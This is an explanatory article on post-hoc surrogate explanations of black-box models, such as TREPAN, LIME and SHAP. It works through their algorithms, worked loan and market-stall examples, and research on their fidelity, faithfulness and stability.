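# Post-hoc surrogate explanations of black-box models: how plausible simplifications can be unfaithful

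## What is a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision, produced after the decision by something other than the process that made it. Usually, a much simpler model imitates the complicated one that made the decision, and people read the simpler model to learn why the complicated one decided as it did. The two best-known tools of this kind are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which both work with almost any model.

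### Models, features and black boxes

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that a computer has tuned on past cases to turn a description of a case into an output. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, debts, savings, years in the current job and postcode to estimate the probability of default. Each of these inputs is called a feature. The lender refuses the loan if the probability is above some cut-off. To train the model, the lender runs an algorithm that adjusts it until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the records of which past borrowers repaid.

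Some models are simple enough for a person to read. The lender could use a points table, which adds points for income and subtracts points for each missed payment, or a short decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions ending in approval or refusal. Anyone with the table can work out the decision by hand and see what would change it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself. Size also matters, because a weighted sum stops being readable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

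A black-box model is one whose outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. A lender may have bought the model from a vendor who keeps the code secret, or may own all the code and still not understand how the model reaches its decisions. Gradient boosting, for instance, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. It is the most common type of model in British finance, with 32% of reported uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). A loan officer could read any one of the trees, but would find it much harder to read five hundred of them together and work out why one application failed.

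When nobody can read a model directly, people explain its outputs with what Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call secondary methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible. But they note that nobody knows how to build a readable equivalent of many modern models, including language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

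Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, such as "this model refuses applicants mostly because of debt and missed payments." A local explanation covers one decision, such as "this applicant was refused mainly because of her savings." A feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may play no part in a particular case, and a feature that decides one case may matter little overall. Ribeiro and colleagues make this point in defence of local explanations, which can be short and accurate about one case even when no short description of the whole model would be accurate.

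### From fitted trees to LIME and SHAP

The idea is older than either tool. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) already reviewed a body of work on turning neural networks into readable rules. Some of these methods translated a network's internal connections into rules. Others, as *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes them, used only the network's inputs and outputs. The second approach led to today's tools, and its best-known early example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik published in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996).

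TREPAN fits a decision tree to a neural network. It first runs the training cases through the network and trains the tree on the network's predictions instead of the true answers. It then grows the tree one question at a time. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data because each question splits the remaining cases into smaller groups. At each point in the tree, TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating artificial cases that satisfy all the questions so far. It runs these cases through the network and uses the predictions to choose the next question. It always extends the tree where the tree's predictions still differ most from the network's, and it stops at a preset size, which was 15 questions in the published experiments.

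A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and then shown to people in its place. *Concept Tree* (2019), which builds on TREPAN, uses a surrogate in this way. In daily use, the black box classifies the cases and the surrogate tree provides the explanations.

Craven and Shavlik tested their trees on four tasks, with cases that had not been used to train the network or build the tree. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree from the data without using a network.

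| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoter regions in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The last column measures how often the tree agreed with the network, whereas accuracy measures how often a model is correct. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on one test case in seven. TREPAN's trees were small, with an average of 10 questions on the protein-coding task, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik took small size as a sign that people would understand the trees, but they did not test the trees on any readers.

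Twenty years later, LIME made the approach local, imitating the model around one case rather than everywhere. It fits a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs on altered copies of that case. The result is a feature attribution, a list of numbers giving how much each feature contributed to the model's output. In Ribeiro and colleagues' introductory example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. A doctor can then decide whether to trust the prediction.

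SHAP, introduced in 2017, also produces feature attributions, but it divides the prediction among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule was not new to statistics. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) cites a game-theoretic analysis of regression from 2001 and a method for explaining individual predictions from 2014. Lundberg and Lee added a common framework. They treated any explanation as an "explanation model" that approximates the original model, and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all use explanation models of the same form, a sum of feature contributions. In this framework, SHAP's list of numbers is also a surrogate for the model at a single input.

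Both tools are now widely used. Among the 118 firms that answered the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of those using AI applied some explainability method. The most common methods were general rankings of feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. Of the 15 language-processing specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME. Scientists use SHAP to look for patterns in nature as well as in models. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) counted 56 papers that applied explainable AI to scientific discovery and found SHAP in 39 of them, although the search terms included "SHAP", which will have raised its share. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners, who earlier used LIME and SHAP without modification, increasingly adapt them to show the features their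 own audiences care about.

Research interest has partly moved away from feature attribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and only 18% dealt with feature attribution or its counterpart for images. But when the same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project. Their reasons for choosing a method included ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), popularity (47.1%), and rigorous research behind it (29.4%). Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. The sample is small, and people who like these tools were probably more willing to answer.

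### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Such a check would measure fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. Fidelity is usually the share of cases on which the two agree, as shown in the last column of the table above. Anyone who can run the model on a set of cases can compute it.

Faithfulness is harder to assess. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two, and give the SHAP paper as an example. That paper does count agreement with human intuition, measured in user studies, as a point in SHAP's favour. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when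 it matches the model's behaviour near one case, which is fidelity in the terms used here.

An invented example of loan refusals shows how much the three can differ. A lender has 1,000 past applicants and a model with hundreds of trees. Despite its many trees, the model simply refuses all 300 applicants from three postcodes and approves the other 700. Nobody at the lender knows this. An analyst fits a one-question surrogate to the model's decisions and gets the rule "refuse anyone with less than two years in their current job". The rule fits well because it describes 280 of the 300 applicants from those postcodes and only 30 of the other 700. The surrogate and the model agree on those 280 refusals and on 670 approvals, so fidelity is 95%.

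Ms Lane lives in one of the three postcodes and started her job 14 months ago. When she asks why she was turned down for a loan, the lender tells her that she has not been in her job long enough. This explanation is plausible because lenders do care about steady work, but it is wrong. The model would have rejected her even if she had been in the job for ten years, and would have approved her if she had lived one street over. If she believes the explanation, waits a year and applies again, the model will reject her again.

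A faithful explanation can also be implausible or have poor fidelity. A loan officer who saw "postcode" as the sole reason might take it for a fault in the software. If the lender retrains the model and it now also refuses 200 applicants from other postcodes because of their debts, the rule "refuse the three postcodes" agrees with the model on only 800 of the 1,000 cases, but it still gives the right reason for Ms Lane's refusal.

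Readers cannot easily notice any of this. The doctor in the flu example can check LIME's list of symptoms against her medical knowledge, but not against the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They apply the same tests to models described as readable by design, because such descriptions have sometimes been wrong. Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than sort methods into faithful and unfaithful.

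### Measuring discrimination

Much of the worry about unfaithful explanations concerns protected attributes, characteristics such as race or sex on which a decision may not lawfully or ethically rest. One common measure of unequal treatment is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions:

gap = (share of group A approved) − (share of group B approved)

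Suppose that 400 of the lender's 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that 240 of them live in the three postcodes, compared with 60 of the other 600. The original model approves 160 of the 400 (40%) and 540 of the 600 (90%), a gap of 50 percentage points. The model does not use ethnicity as a feature, but postcode carries much of the same information, and an explanation based on time in the job does not reveal the gap. The analyst here made an honest mistake, but using a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair is called fairwashing.

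The gap in outcomes does not show what caused it. A lender could produce the same gap by directly using ethnicity, or by using postcode or incomes that differ between the groups, so people want an explanation as well.

Researchers who study these problems need records of real people that include protected attributes, and they return again and again to the same few public datasets:

- COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica released in 2016, covers some 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their race, sex, criminal history, score from a commercial risk-assessment tool of that name, and whether they reoffended within two years.
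- Adult Income holds about 49,000 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict from details such as education, occupation, race and sex whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features, including age and a combined entry for sex and marital status, and marks each applicant as a good or a bad credit risk.

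## How does LIME explain a single decision?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only a model's outputs, so it works on a vendor's secret model as well as on one the lender built.

### The algorithm

LIME starts by redescribing the case in terms a person can read. A text becomes a list of words, each present or absent. A photograph becomes a set of patches of similar neighbouring pixels, each visible or greyed out. The model may work on something quite different, such as the colour value of every pixel, but the explanation will mention only words or patches. LIME then takes five steps:

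1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, called perturbed inputs, by removing words or patches at random.
2. It runs every copy through the model and records the output, for instance the probability that the photograph shows a wolf.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few words or patches to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.
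5. It shows the coefficients of that sum to the user. A positive coefficient means that the word or patch pushes the output up, and a negative one that it pushes the output down.

In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, f is the black-box model, x is the case and g is a candidate surrogate. LIME looks for the g that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

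The sum runs over all the altered copies. For each copy, z is the version that goes into the model, and z′ records which parts were kept (1) or removed (0). The difference f(z) − g(z′) is the surrogate's error on that copy, and squaring it makes large errors count disproportionately.

LIME gives each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width, or bandwidth, σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02, and one at 3σ has a weight of about 0.0001.

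Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the published version, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of the chosen features.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these choices restrict what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will approximate it well. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user, who could then discount explanations from surrogates that fit poorly.

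### Snow, wolves and huskies

In their best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

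Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw ten of the model's predictions. Eight were right, but the model mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who said it might be using snow rose from 12 to 25.

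The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. The flaw was also easy for LIME to show, since snow fills whole patches of a photograph.

Another of their examples is more persuasive because nobody had planted the flaw. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects.

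Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models when they knew which words the models used. They trained decision trees and small weighted-sum models to classify book and DVD reviews, and each model used at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words. However, both kinds of model were simple enough to read without LIME, and the test counted only whether a word appeared in the explanation, not whether its coefficient was right.

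### The size of the neighbourhood

No kernel width is obviously correct, and the choice can change the explanation greatly. Take a model that approves everyone who earns at least 50 thousand and refuses everyone else, with an output of 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. An applicant who earns 48 thousand asks how much her income mattered. For simplicity, suppose that LIME queries the model at only three incomes, weights them equally and fits a straight line.

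| Incomes tried | Model's outputs | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 47, 48, 49 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 38, 48, 58 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.05 |
| 8, 48, 88 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.0125 |

The slope is the change in output for each extra thousand of income. In the narrowest neighbourhood the slope is 0, so income seems irrelevant, although it is the only input the model uses. Sampling ten thousand either side gives a slope of 0.05, and forty thousand either side gives 0.0125. If the outer samples lie h thousand either side of 48 thousand, the slope is 0 when h is below 2 and 1/(2h) otherwise. It therefore jumps to 0.25 when h reaches 2, then shrinks as h grows.

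Each line is the best fit to its three points, so the arithmetic is correct. But the importance given to income depends on the neighbourhood, and no reader could recover the rule "50 or more" from "0.05". Both lines fitted to the wider neighbourhoods also give the applicant herself an output of one third, where the model gives 0.

LIME's standard code for tabular data uses bands of values instead of slopes, cutting each numerical feature into four bands that each hold a quarter of the reference data. It then generates 5,000 artificial cases by picking a random band for each feature and a value within that band. The surrogate's only input for each feature is whether the artificial case falls in the same band as the real one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, given enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bands the real case falls in.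 Small changes to the case therefore make no difference until it crosses into another band, when the explanation can change completely.

Suppose the income bands are below 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 65, and above 65, and three quarters of the artificial incomes between 45 and 65 are 50 or more. Because income is the only feature that matters, its coefficient for the applicant who earns 48 is the average output in her band minus the average output in the other three. This is 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.42, so LIME would list "income between 45 and 65" as counting in favour of approval, although the model refused her solely because of her income. An applicant who earned 52 and got the loan would see the same explanation.

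The standard code also samples each feature separately, ignoring correlations between features. LIME may therefore query the model about a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A dishonest lender can exploit the difference between such perturbed inputs and real applicants.

### When LIME recovers a simple model

A weighted sum should be the easiest model for LIME to explain, since the surrogate has the same form. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the coefficients LIME gives in this case, using a slightly simplified version of its code for tabular data. The result is partly reassuring, because each coefficient is proportional to the rate at which the model's output changes with that feature, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

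However, the factor of proportionality varies between features. One of Garreau and von Luxburg's test models was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and its eight other features had no effect. The two active features matter equally, but LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ one of about −4.1. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation but x₁ remained.

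This happens because LIME in effect compares the model's outputs for samples inside the case's band with its outputs for samples outside. The samples outside include both higher and lower values of x₂. At one kernel width, the weighted average of x₂ outside the band equals the average inside, so the comparison shows no difference and the coefficient is zero. That width depends on where the case sits in its band, so a width that works for one applicant may give the same feature a zero coefficient for another. In their later paper on the standard code, Garreau and von Luxburg again found that a coefficient can cancel out at certain widths.

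They advise users not to read much into the size of LIME's coefficients. They also show that the surrogate's output for the case being explained generally differs from the model's, and that taking more samples does not remove the difference. A linear model is a favourable test for LIME, and they expect LIME to do worse on complicated models.

### Repeat runs and near-identical cases

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a model of 500 decision trees on breast-cancer data. They then ran LIME 100 times on one patient, each time using 1,000 altered copies and listing the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

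"S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation" attributes the variation between repeated LIME explanations to random sampling combined with Lasso. Lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that correlates best with what the surrogate has not yet explained. When two candidates are almost level, the random sample determines which one is chosen, and the choice affects every later step. S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate would probably still lead in a fresh sample, and generates more artificial cases if it would not. It also needs an upper limit on the number of cases, because no amount of sampling can separate two features that matter equally.

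The variation can be worse with images. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain one photograph twice with different random seeds, the numbers that start the random draw. Even with 16,384 altered copies per run, the overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, where 1 means identical. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's image explanations also change with the number of copies.

Tan and colleagues traced the problem to the weights, which Ribeiro and colleagues had expected to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". LIME's standard kernel width for images is 0.25, which is so narrow that almost every copy gets a negligible weight. If a photograph has 20 patches, a typical copy has lost half of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a copy that has lost only one patch has a weight of just 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 copies have lost one patch or none, so on average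 there is one in every three runs of 16,384 copies. With so little evidence, the result depends mostly on a penalty in the image version of LIME that pulls all coefficients towards zero.

A wider neighbourhood makes LIME's explanations vary less from run to run, but they then describe a larger region than the user asked about. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, with the standard settings for tables, the coefficients stabilise as the number of samples grows, and they recommend using as many samples as possible. The standard width for tables is three quarters of the square root of the number of features, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, consider too large to be truly local.

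The same tension affects explanations of similar cases. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input and searched for the largest ratio near each case. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but for a small neural network, their explanations of neighbouring points differed considerably. When the researchers added faint noise to images of handwritten digits, the network's confidence in its answer barely changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's changed dramatically in some cases.

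*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proved a limit on this kind of change for a version of LIME that doesn't use bands. The explanation can change no faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the kernel width, so halving the width doubles the limit.

It is less clear that similar cases should always get similar explanations. Because the lender's model changes abruptly at an income of 50, a faithful explanation of its decision at 48 may have to differ from one at 30. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see every influence on it, including erratic ones. They argue that people who use the model to learn about the world need explanations steadier than the model itself.

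*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two kinds of transparent model, for which the correct attributions could be calculated. LIME was the least robust of the three but the most accurate on two measures of similarity to the correct attributions. This suggests that checking whether explanations are stable between neighbouring cases is a poor substitute for checking whether they are faithful. Disagreement between repeat runs is harder to justify, because neither the model nor the case has changed. If one run ranks savings above debt and the next reverses them, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

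### Curved, tree-based and resampled versions

Researchers have proposed fixes for LIME almost since it appeared. One early proposal merged the pictures from several runs into one. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) observes that this made the differences between runs less noticeable without investigating their source. Another proposal replaced the random copies with real training cases. This makes the explanation repeatable, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the explanation can approximate the model badly where training cases are sparse. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, draws copies close to the case instead of drawing them everywhere and then giving most of them little weight.

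*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 13 earlier variants of LIME, most of which still fit a weighted sum. The paper proposes NDT-LIME, which fits a small decision tree around the case and then softens the tree's yes-or-no questions into gradual transitions, so that the surrogate can follow a curved boundary. HF-LIME, from Shrestha and colleagues, fits a surrogate made of straight pieces joined at bends to samples drawn from a ball around the case.

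*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes where the samples lie. It starts with 150 points near the case and pushes each one just far enough to flip the model's decision. It then pushes the point back until the decision flips again. ABLE fits a simple surrogate to the resulting 150 pairs, each with one point on each side of the model's decision boundary.

The table compares these methods with ordinary LIME. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

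| Method | Fidelity, LIME → variant | Stability, LIME → variant |
|---|---|---|
| HF-LIME | typical error 64.8% lower | agreement between explanations not measured |
| NDT-LIME, average of eight datasets | R² 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.96 (similarity of coefficients in repeat runs) |
| ABLE, version with the highest fidelity | R² 0.50 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.92 (overlap of top five features after a tiny change to the case) |
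| ABLE, version that needs only the model's outputs | R² 0.50 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.90 (same measure) |

HF-LIME's gains in fidelity are large, but much of its advantage seems to come from how it draws samples rather than from the curves it fits. An older method called LEMON also draws samples from a ball but fits an ordinary weighted sum to them. It reduced LIME's error by 47% in the tests by Shrestha and colleagues. These tests somewhat favoured both methods, because the researchers measured errors on points drawn in the same way as the methods' own samples. Errors also remain considerable in wide neighbourhoods. For a neural network trained on credit data, at LIME's standard width, HF-LIME reduced the typical error from 0.650 to 0.308, which is still large for a probability between 0 and 1.

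NDT-LIME had higher fidelity than ordinary LIME on seven of the eight datasets. The biggest improvement was on Californian house prices, where R² rose from 0.297 to 0.960, although an ordinary decision tree reached 0.890. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the simple weighted sum did better, with an R² of 0.865 against 0.713. NDT-LIME was less stable on all eight datasets, and on images of digits stability fell from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs may help people find the most faithful explanation. They would need a way to recognise it, and an applicant who receives the result of a single run has no other runs to compare it with.

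Their similarity scores for ordinary LIME were all 0.98 or higher, while Zhou and colleagues found that the top five features changed from run to run. Both results are possible because a few large coefficients dominate the similarity score. The fourth and fifth features can change between runs and hardly affect the score, though a loan applicant who receives a list of five reasons would notice the change.

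ABLE had the best fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and neural network. In one of these, a network that classifies forest cover, R² rose from 0.026 to 0.972. However, Khadka and colleagues scored each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, so not all the methods were tested on the same samples. For one of the networks trained on the Adult Income data, LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874. GLIME had the same average fidelity as LIME and slightly better stability, at 0.90.

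Three of the four versions of ABLE need access to the model's internal calculations, which an outside auditor may not have. The fourth works from outputs alone but takes two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

ABLE also has a slightly different aim, because it describes the nearest decision boundary and not the model's behaviour around the case. For the applicant on 48, its pairs would lie just below and just above 50, so the surrogate would put the boundary in the right place, which is more useful to her than a slope of 0.05. The steepness of the fitted curve would still depend on how closely the pairs bracket the boundary, so the number attached to "income" would partly depend on the settings.

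None of the newer methods settles how large a neighbourhood should be. HF-LIME's errors vary with the kernel width, and ABLE's fidelity declines as its starting radius grows. All three papers measure success by how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, but a surrogate can match those outputs while misrepresenting how the model produces them. The more flexible surrogates may also be harder to read. HF-LIME can combine several nonlinear effects and interactions between features. The HF-LIME paper describes this as about as easy to interpret as a weighted sum, but does not test that on readers.

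## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides that difference among the case's features. It uses the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation.

### Sharing a payout

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara can run a market stall in any combination. Anna alone would earn £60 a day, Ben £30 and Clara nothing. Anna and Ben together would earn £120, Anna and Clara £90, and Ben and Clara £30. All three together earn £150 and need a fair way to divide it.

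Shapley's method is to imagine the three people arriving one at a time and credit each with the resulting rise in earnings. The rise depends on who is already there, so the method averages each person's credit over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Anna adds | Ben adds | Clara adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Clara | £60 | £60 | £30 |
| Anna, Clara, Ben | £60 | £60 | £30 |
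| Ben, Anna, Clara | £90 | £30 | £30 |
| Ben, Clara, Anna | £120 | £30 | £0 |
| Clara, Anna, Ben | £90 | £60 | £0 |
| Clara, Ben, Anna | £120 | £30 | £0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **£90** | **£45** | **£15** |

As a formula, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, including the empty group. v(S) is the payoff group S can earn, |S| is its size and n is the number of players. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For Anna and the group containing only Ben, this share is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, because only one of the six orders puts Ben before her and Clara after her.

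The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The shares add up to the whole payout.
- Two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined payout is the sum of their shares in the separate games.

The last condition, additivity, has less to do with fairness than the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a standard game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules for dividing the prediction could also meet the remaining conditions.

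### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players. The payoff of a set of features is the output to expect from the model when those features have the case's values and the others are unknown. With every feature unknown, this is the average output over the baseline data, the reference cases that the user supplies. With every feature known, it is the model's actual output. The attributions therefore add up:

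output for the case = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

If a lender's model predicts a 30% risk of default on average and 55% for one applicant, SHAP divides the 25-percentage-point difference among the model's inputs. It might assign +20 to her debts, +10 to her savings and −5 to her years in the job.

Lundberg and Lee restate the axioms as three properties of an explanation. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the model's output for the case. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case has an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's attribution does not fall. They prove that among explanations that are sums of feature contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, with its usual settings, can violate local accuracy, as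 it did for the applicant whose surrogate output one third where the model output 0.

This proof takes the payoffs as given. Calculating them differently gives different Shapley values, which are also unique for those payoffs. Most disputes about SHAP are about how to calculate the payoffs.

The attributions are easiest to interpret when the model is a weighted sum of independent features. Each feature's attribution is then its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If every extra thousand in savings adds 2 points to a credit score and the average applicant has 5 thousand, savings contributes −4 points for an applicant with 3 thousand.

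SHAP values are harder to interpret for other models. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. Every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value, so if the inputs are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. They also describe a model with a single input x and the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard bell curve around zero. The output peaks at x = 1, where x gets an attribution of +2. A person with that value might conclude that a higher x would raise her score, when any change would lower it.

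### Kernel SHAP

The exact calculation needs the payoff of every possible set of features, which means more than a million sets for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose method in Lundberg and Lee's paper, gets by with fewer. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of the case, each of which keeps some features and replaces the others. It has no penalty for complexity, and it gives a copy that keeps k of the n features the weight

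π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. With four features, copies that keep one or three features have a weight of 0.25, and copies that keep two have a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the copy that keeps everything and for the one that keeps nothing, which forces the surrogate to match both the model's output for the case and the average output.

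Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP is therefore a version of LIME that weights the copies differently. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the case, whereas Kernel SHAP gives as much weight to a copy that keeps a single feature as to one that replaces a single feature. Its surrogate therefore does not describe a small neighbourhood around the case.

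The proof assumes a fit to all the sets. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses a random sample of the sets, and Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, note that the resulting error has no known bound. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values for a class of logical models that allows exact calculation. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

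### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill in values for the unknown features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example in which the choice of values matters. A model takes two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Half the cases in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), so the two features are always equal. The case to explain is (1, 1). Its output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has 0.5 to divide between the two features.

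Suppose we know only that feature 2 is 1. Independent filling-in draws feature 1 from all the cases, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the expected output is 0.5. Conditional filling-in draws feature 1 only from cases in which feature 2 is 1, so feature 1 and the output are always 1.

| Features known | Payoff, independent filling-in | Payoff, conditional filling-in |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
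| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution to feature 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution to feature 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

With independent filling-in, feature 1 adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second, and feature 2 adds nothing. With conditional filling-in, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 across the two orders.

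Independent filling-in gives all the credit to the feature the model uses, but it queries the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Conditional filling-in uses only combinations that occur in the data, but gives half the credit to a feature the model ignores.

Researchers also call independent filling-in "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional filling-in "observational". Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling-in, but their Kernel SHAP method fills in independently. They presented this as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. TreeSHAP, a fast version for models made of decision trees, offers more than one method. Its recent releases fill in independently by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

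### Which version is right?

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. In their view, a model's inputs cause its output, however the features are causally related in the outside world. They say that to find the effect of one input, one should set it directly and leave the others as they would otherwise have been, which is what independent filling-in does. They worried that other researchers would make the software conditional, thinking this would improve it.

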